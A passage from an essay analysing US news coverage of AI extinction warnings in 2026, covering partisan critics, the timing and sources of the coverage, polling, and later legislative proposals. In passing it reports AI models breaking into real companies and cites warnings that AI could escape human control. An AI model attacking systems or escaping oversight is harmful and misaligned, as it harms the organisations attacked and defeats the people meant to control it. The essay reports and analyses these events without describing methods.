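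News coverage of AI risks was already politically divided before Trump called the danger a hoax, so he probably widened an existing split. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared reporting on AI risks in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It found that news outlets in different countries prioritised different risks. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also emphasised different risks and used politicised language about them.

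### What critics on the left and right objected to

Critics on the left and right agreed that journalists had repeated the industry's warnings too readily. They disagreed about who benefited.

Conservative critics saw the warnings about AI as a familiar kind of scare. Gainor (2026), in *The AI apocalypse is the media's latest scare campaign. Don't buy it*, blames a "Fear Industrial Complex" of media, activists and politicians and, like Trump, compares the warnings with those about climate change. The comparison is awkward for both men because the climate has warmed much as scientists predicted, even though some activists' deadlines for disaster have passed. Fox News' column on the networks makes a better complaint, that the broadcasts offered "forecasts, not facts". Warnings of extinction are forecasts, but the networks also report forecasts of hurricanes, and Tyrangiel used his time on *Today*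 to describe an attack that had already happened.

Bonilla went further and suggested that the "Elitist Media" were campaigning for regulatory capture. For that to be true, the networks would have to care which AI company wins. His evidence, that ABC and NBC sounded frightened, doesn't show that they do.

On the left, Bode accused the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. None of the lines quoted above from NBC, ABC or CBS mentions awareness, so this exaggerates what at least those broadcasts said. Bode also complained that the panic hides a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer function. This may well be true, but someone who fears powerful AI should worry about weak regulators too. Ball (2026) argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story of extinction.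 The companies did help spread it, but I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Yudkowsky was writing about unfriendly AI in 2001, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more carefully that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his business, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also examines the proposal to place evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's investors instead pay evaluators as much as its own staff, the evaluators aren't independent. Karpf expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur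 Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

A government could solve much of this by charging the companies a fee and paying the evaluators itself. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at the other leading companies, so he and Karpf are closer on this point than Karpf's title suggests. The objection applies fully to the voluntary version, the only one Anthropic could start immediately.

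Of these critics, Karpf offers the most plausible version of the view that companies drive the coverage, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. A sincere executive can notice a real danger and then propose remedies that suit his company. But this explains the content of the proposals better than why millions of people heard about them.

### Timing, sources and tone

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a week like this one.

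| | If AI's failures drive coverage | If companies and campaigners drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Coverage peaks when failures come to light | Coverage peaks when insiders make statements or companies need attention |
| Sources | Victims, investigators and independent scientists | Executives, employees and funded advocates |
| Tone | As serious as the damage, with details of what went wrong | Impressed by the technology and easy on the companies' proposals |

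The second explanation fits the timing better at first. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, 55 days before the broadcasts of 14 September. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in during September, but it dated from January, and the broadcasts were mainly about the warnings. The approaching share sales also fit the timing, but only weakly, because companies prepare for months to go public and a warning in almost any week of the autumn would have looked well timed.

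The timing of the September coverage is harder to interpret because insiders at the same two companies had also resigned and issued warnings in February, with far less effect. Between the two months, AI models broke into real companies, so a warning that AI could escape control no longer sounded purely theoretical. Douthat and Tyrangiel both cited the break-ins as a reason to listen. But comparing the two months doesn't show how much the break-ins mattered, because other things had changed too. Coxon's posts went viral, which is partly luck, and within four days the head of the company he had left was calling for a slowdown.

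Most of the sources came from the industry, including the best-known people on both sides of the argument. Coxon had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei, Altman and Musk ran three of the leading companies. Jones also mentions Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within about ten years at 10%. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm, ran the company that sells these firms their chips. Campaign groups were less prominent at the start, which counts against the idea that donors' money set off this wave of coverage.

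An employee who resigns to criticise a company isn't necessarily speaking for it, though. Reporters often learn about dangerous products from insiders, since few other people can see what is happening. Reporters could reasonably rely on Coxon as long as they also looked for evidence that didn't depend on him.

Neither explanation fits the tone of the coverage well. NBC's "Doomsday warning!" went far beyond the damage done so far, which Amodei himself called minimal. The alarm came from predictions, which fits the second explanation. But a successful publicity campaign should not have produced a week in which Fox's hosts questioned the companies' motives, the Associated Press mentioned their share sales, and the president accused the industry's critics of a conspiracy. Trump's response also gave editors a conflict between powerful people, which is news whatever the subject. By the time of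 Muir's introduction, the president's rejection of the warnings came first.

The two explanations, that companies make the news and that events do, may describe different parts of the same sequence. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack helped convince him to call for a slowdown, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing one for weeks. If they meant it, a failure in July led insiders to speak in September, and their statements led to the coverage.

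Researchers could separate the effects of the break-ins and the insiders' statements more clearly by counting the minutes each network gave to AI from 21 July to 7 September and from 8 to 30 September. If the break-ins had already led several evening newscasts before Coxon quit, they would account for most of the coverage. If the networks had barely mentioned them until then, the insiders' statements mattered more.

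### What Americans told pollsters

Hashim and colleagues collected several polls in the week after Trump's posts. They argue that Trump's position was bad politics, so they had a reason to choose polls showing worry. But they also included the poll that least fits their argument.

| Subject of the question | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% saw at least a moderate risk | By Politico, 16 September |
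| Whether AI executives are "telling the truth about real dangers" | 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters thought so | By 18 September |
| Whether AI will cause mass unemployment | 80% thought it somewhat or very likely | By the pollster David Shor, by 18 September |
| Voters' most important issues | AI ranked 22nd, roughly level with crime | By Shor, by 18 September |

The article gives no sample sizes or interview dates. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so 63% would still be a clear majority. The interview dates matter more, because people who answered on 7 September had not heard of Coxon, while those who answered on 15 September had probably seen a week of frightening headlines. Without answers to the same question from an earlier month, it is impossible to tell from the 63% whether the coverage changed anyone's mind. It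 might have, since Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading five headlines about existential threats made people slightly more worried about them.

The wording of the questions also affects what the results show. "At least a moderate risk" combines people who think extinction is a real possibility with those who think it almost certain. The second group made up 17% of Trump's voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's. That is surprising after a week in which Fox and the other networks covered the subject so differently, and it suggests that opinion on extinction had not yet divided by party. The question about executives asked whether they were telling the truth, so someone could answer yes without trusting them to fix the problem.

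AI would probably rank much higher than 22nd if 17% of voters literally believed that it was almost certain to kill everyone. Some of them may have meant only that they were very worried, or expected extinction too far in the future to affect their vote. Others may doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Telling a pollster that AI is dangerous is also easier than putting it ahead of the cost of living. Democrats seem to have read the polls this way, since they kept affordability at the centre of their campaign for Congress.

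These results help explain why the coverage found an audience, but they don't show that editors were following public opinion, since 21 other subjects placed above this one in Shor's ranking.

### Whether the attention lasted

The subject stayed in the news for the rest of September, but the kind of story changed. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), a public-radio programme broadcast on 19 September, examined what it called a "feverish debate". By 28 September, the warnings were news because of how they made people feel. That day CNN ran a feature by Shammas (2026), *Parents confront a new fear*, which begins with Molly Kinder, a researcher on AI and jobs, who read the warnings on her phone just after leaving her four-year-old at school and stopped suddenly in the street.

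A White House summit on AI gave reporters another reason to cover AI safety at the end of the month. Houck (2026) complained in *We Are DOOMED* that ABC and CBS "melt down" over the lack of new regulations. Columnists were still arguing about Coxon in October.

By November the debate had moved from whether to slow down to what a law should require. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had done voluntarily. He objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a useful correction to September's coverage, which often reported a 10% chance of extinction as if nobody could change it.

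On 2 December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the proposals one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. In a proposal from OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had already suggested that laboratories agree on limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026).

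Specialists therefore kept paying attention into December, and the companies kept giving them material. General audiences probably heard less about AI safety, because coverage had peaked in September and general news programmes are unlikely to lead with an essay on auditing requirements. The OECD's running total can't show how quickly coverage declined, because the readings of 29 June and 2 December fall on either side of the peak. Warnings were still reaching the press, however, and made up most of the newest entries in the OECD's monitor on 2 December.
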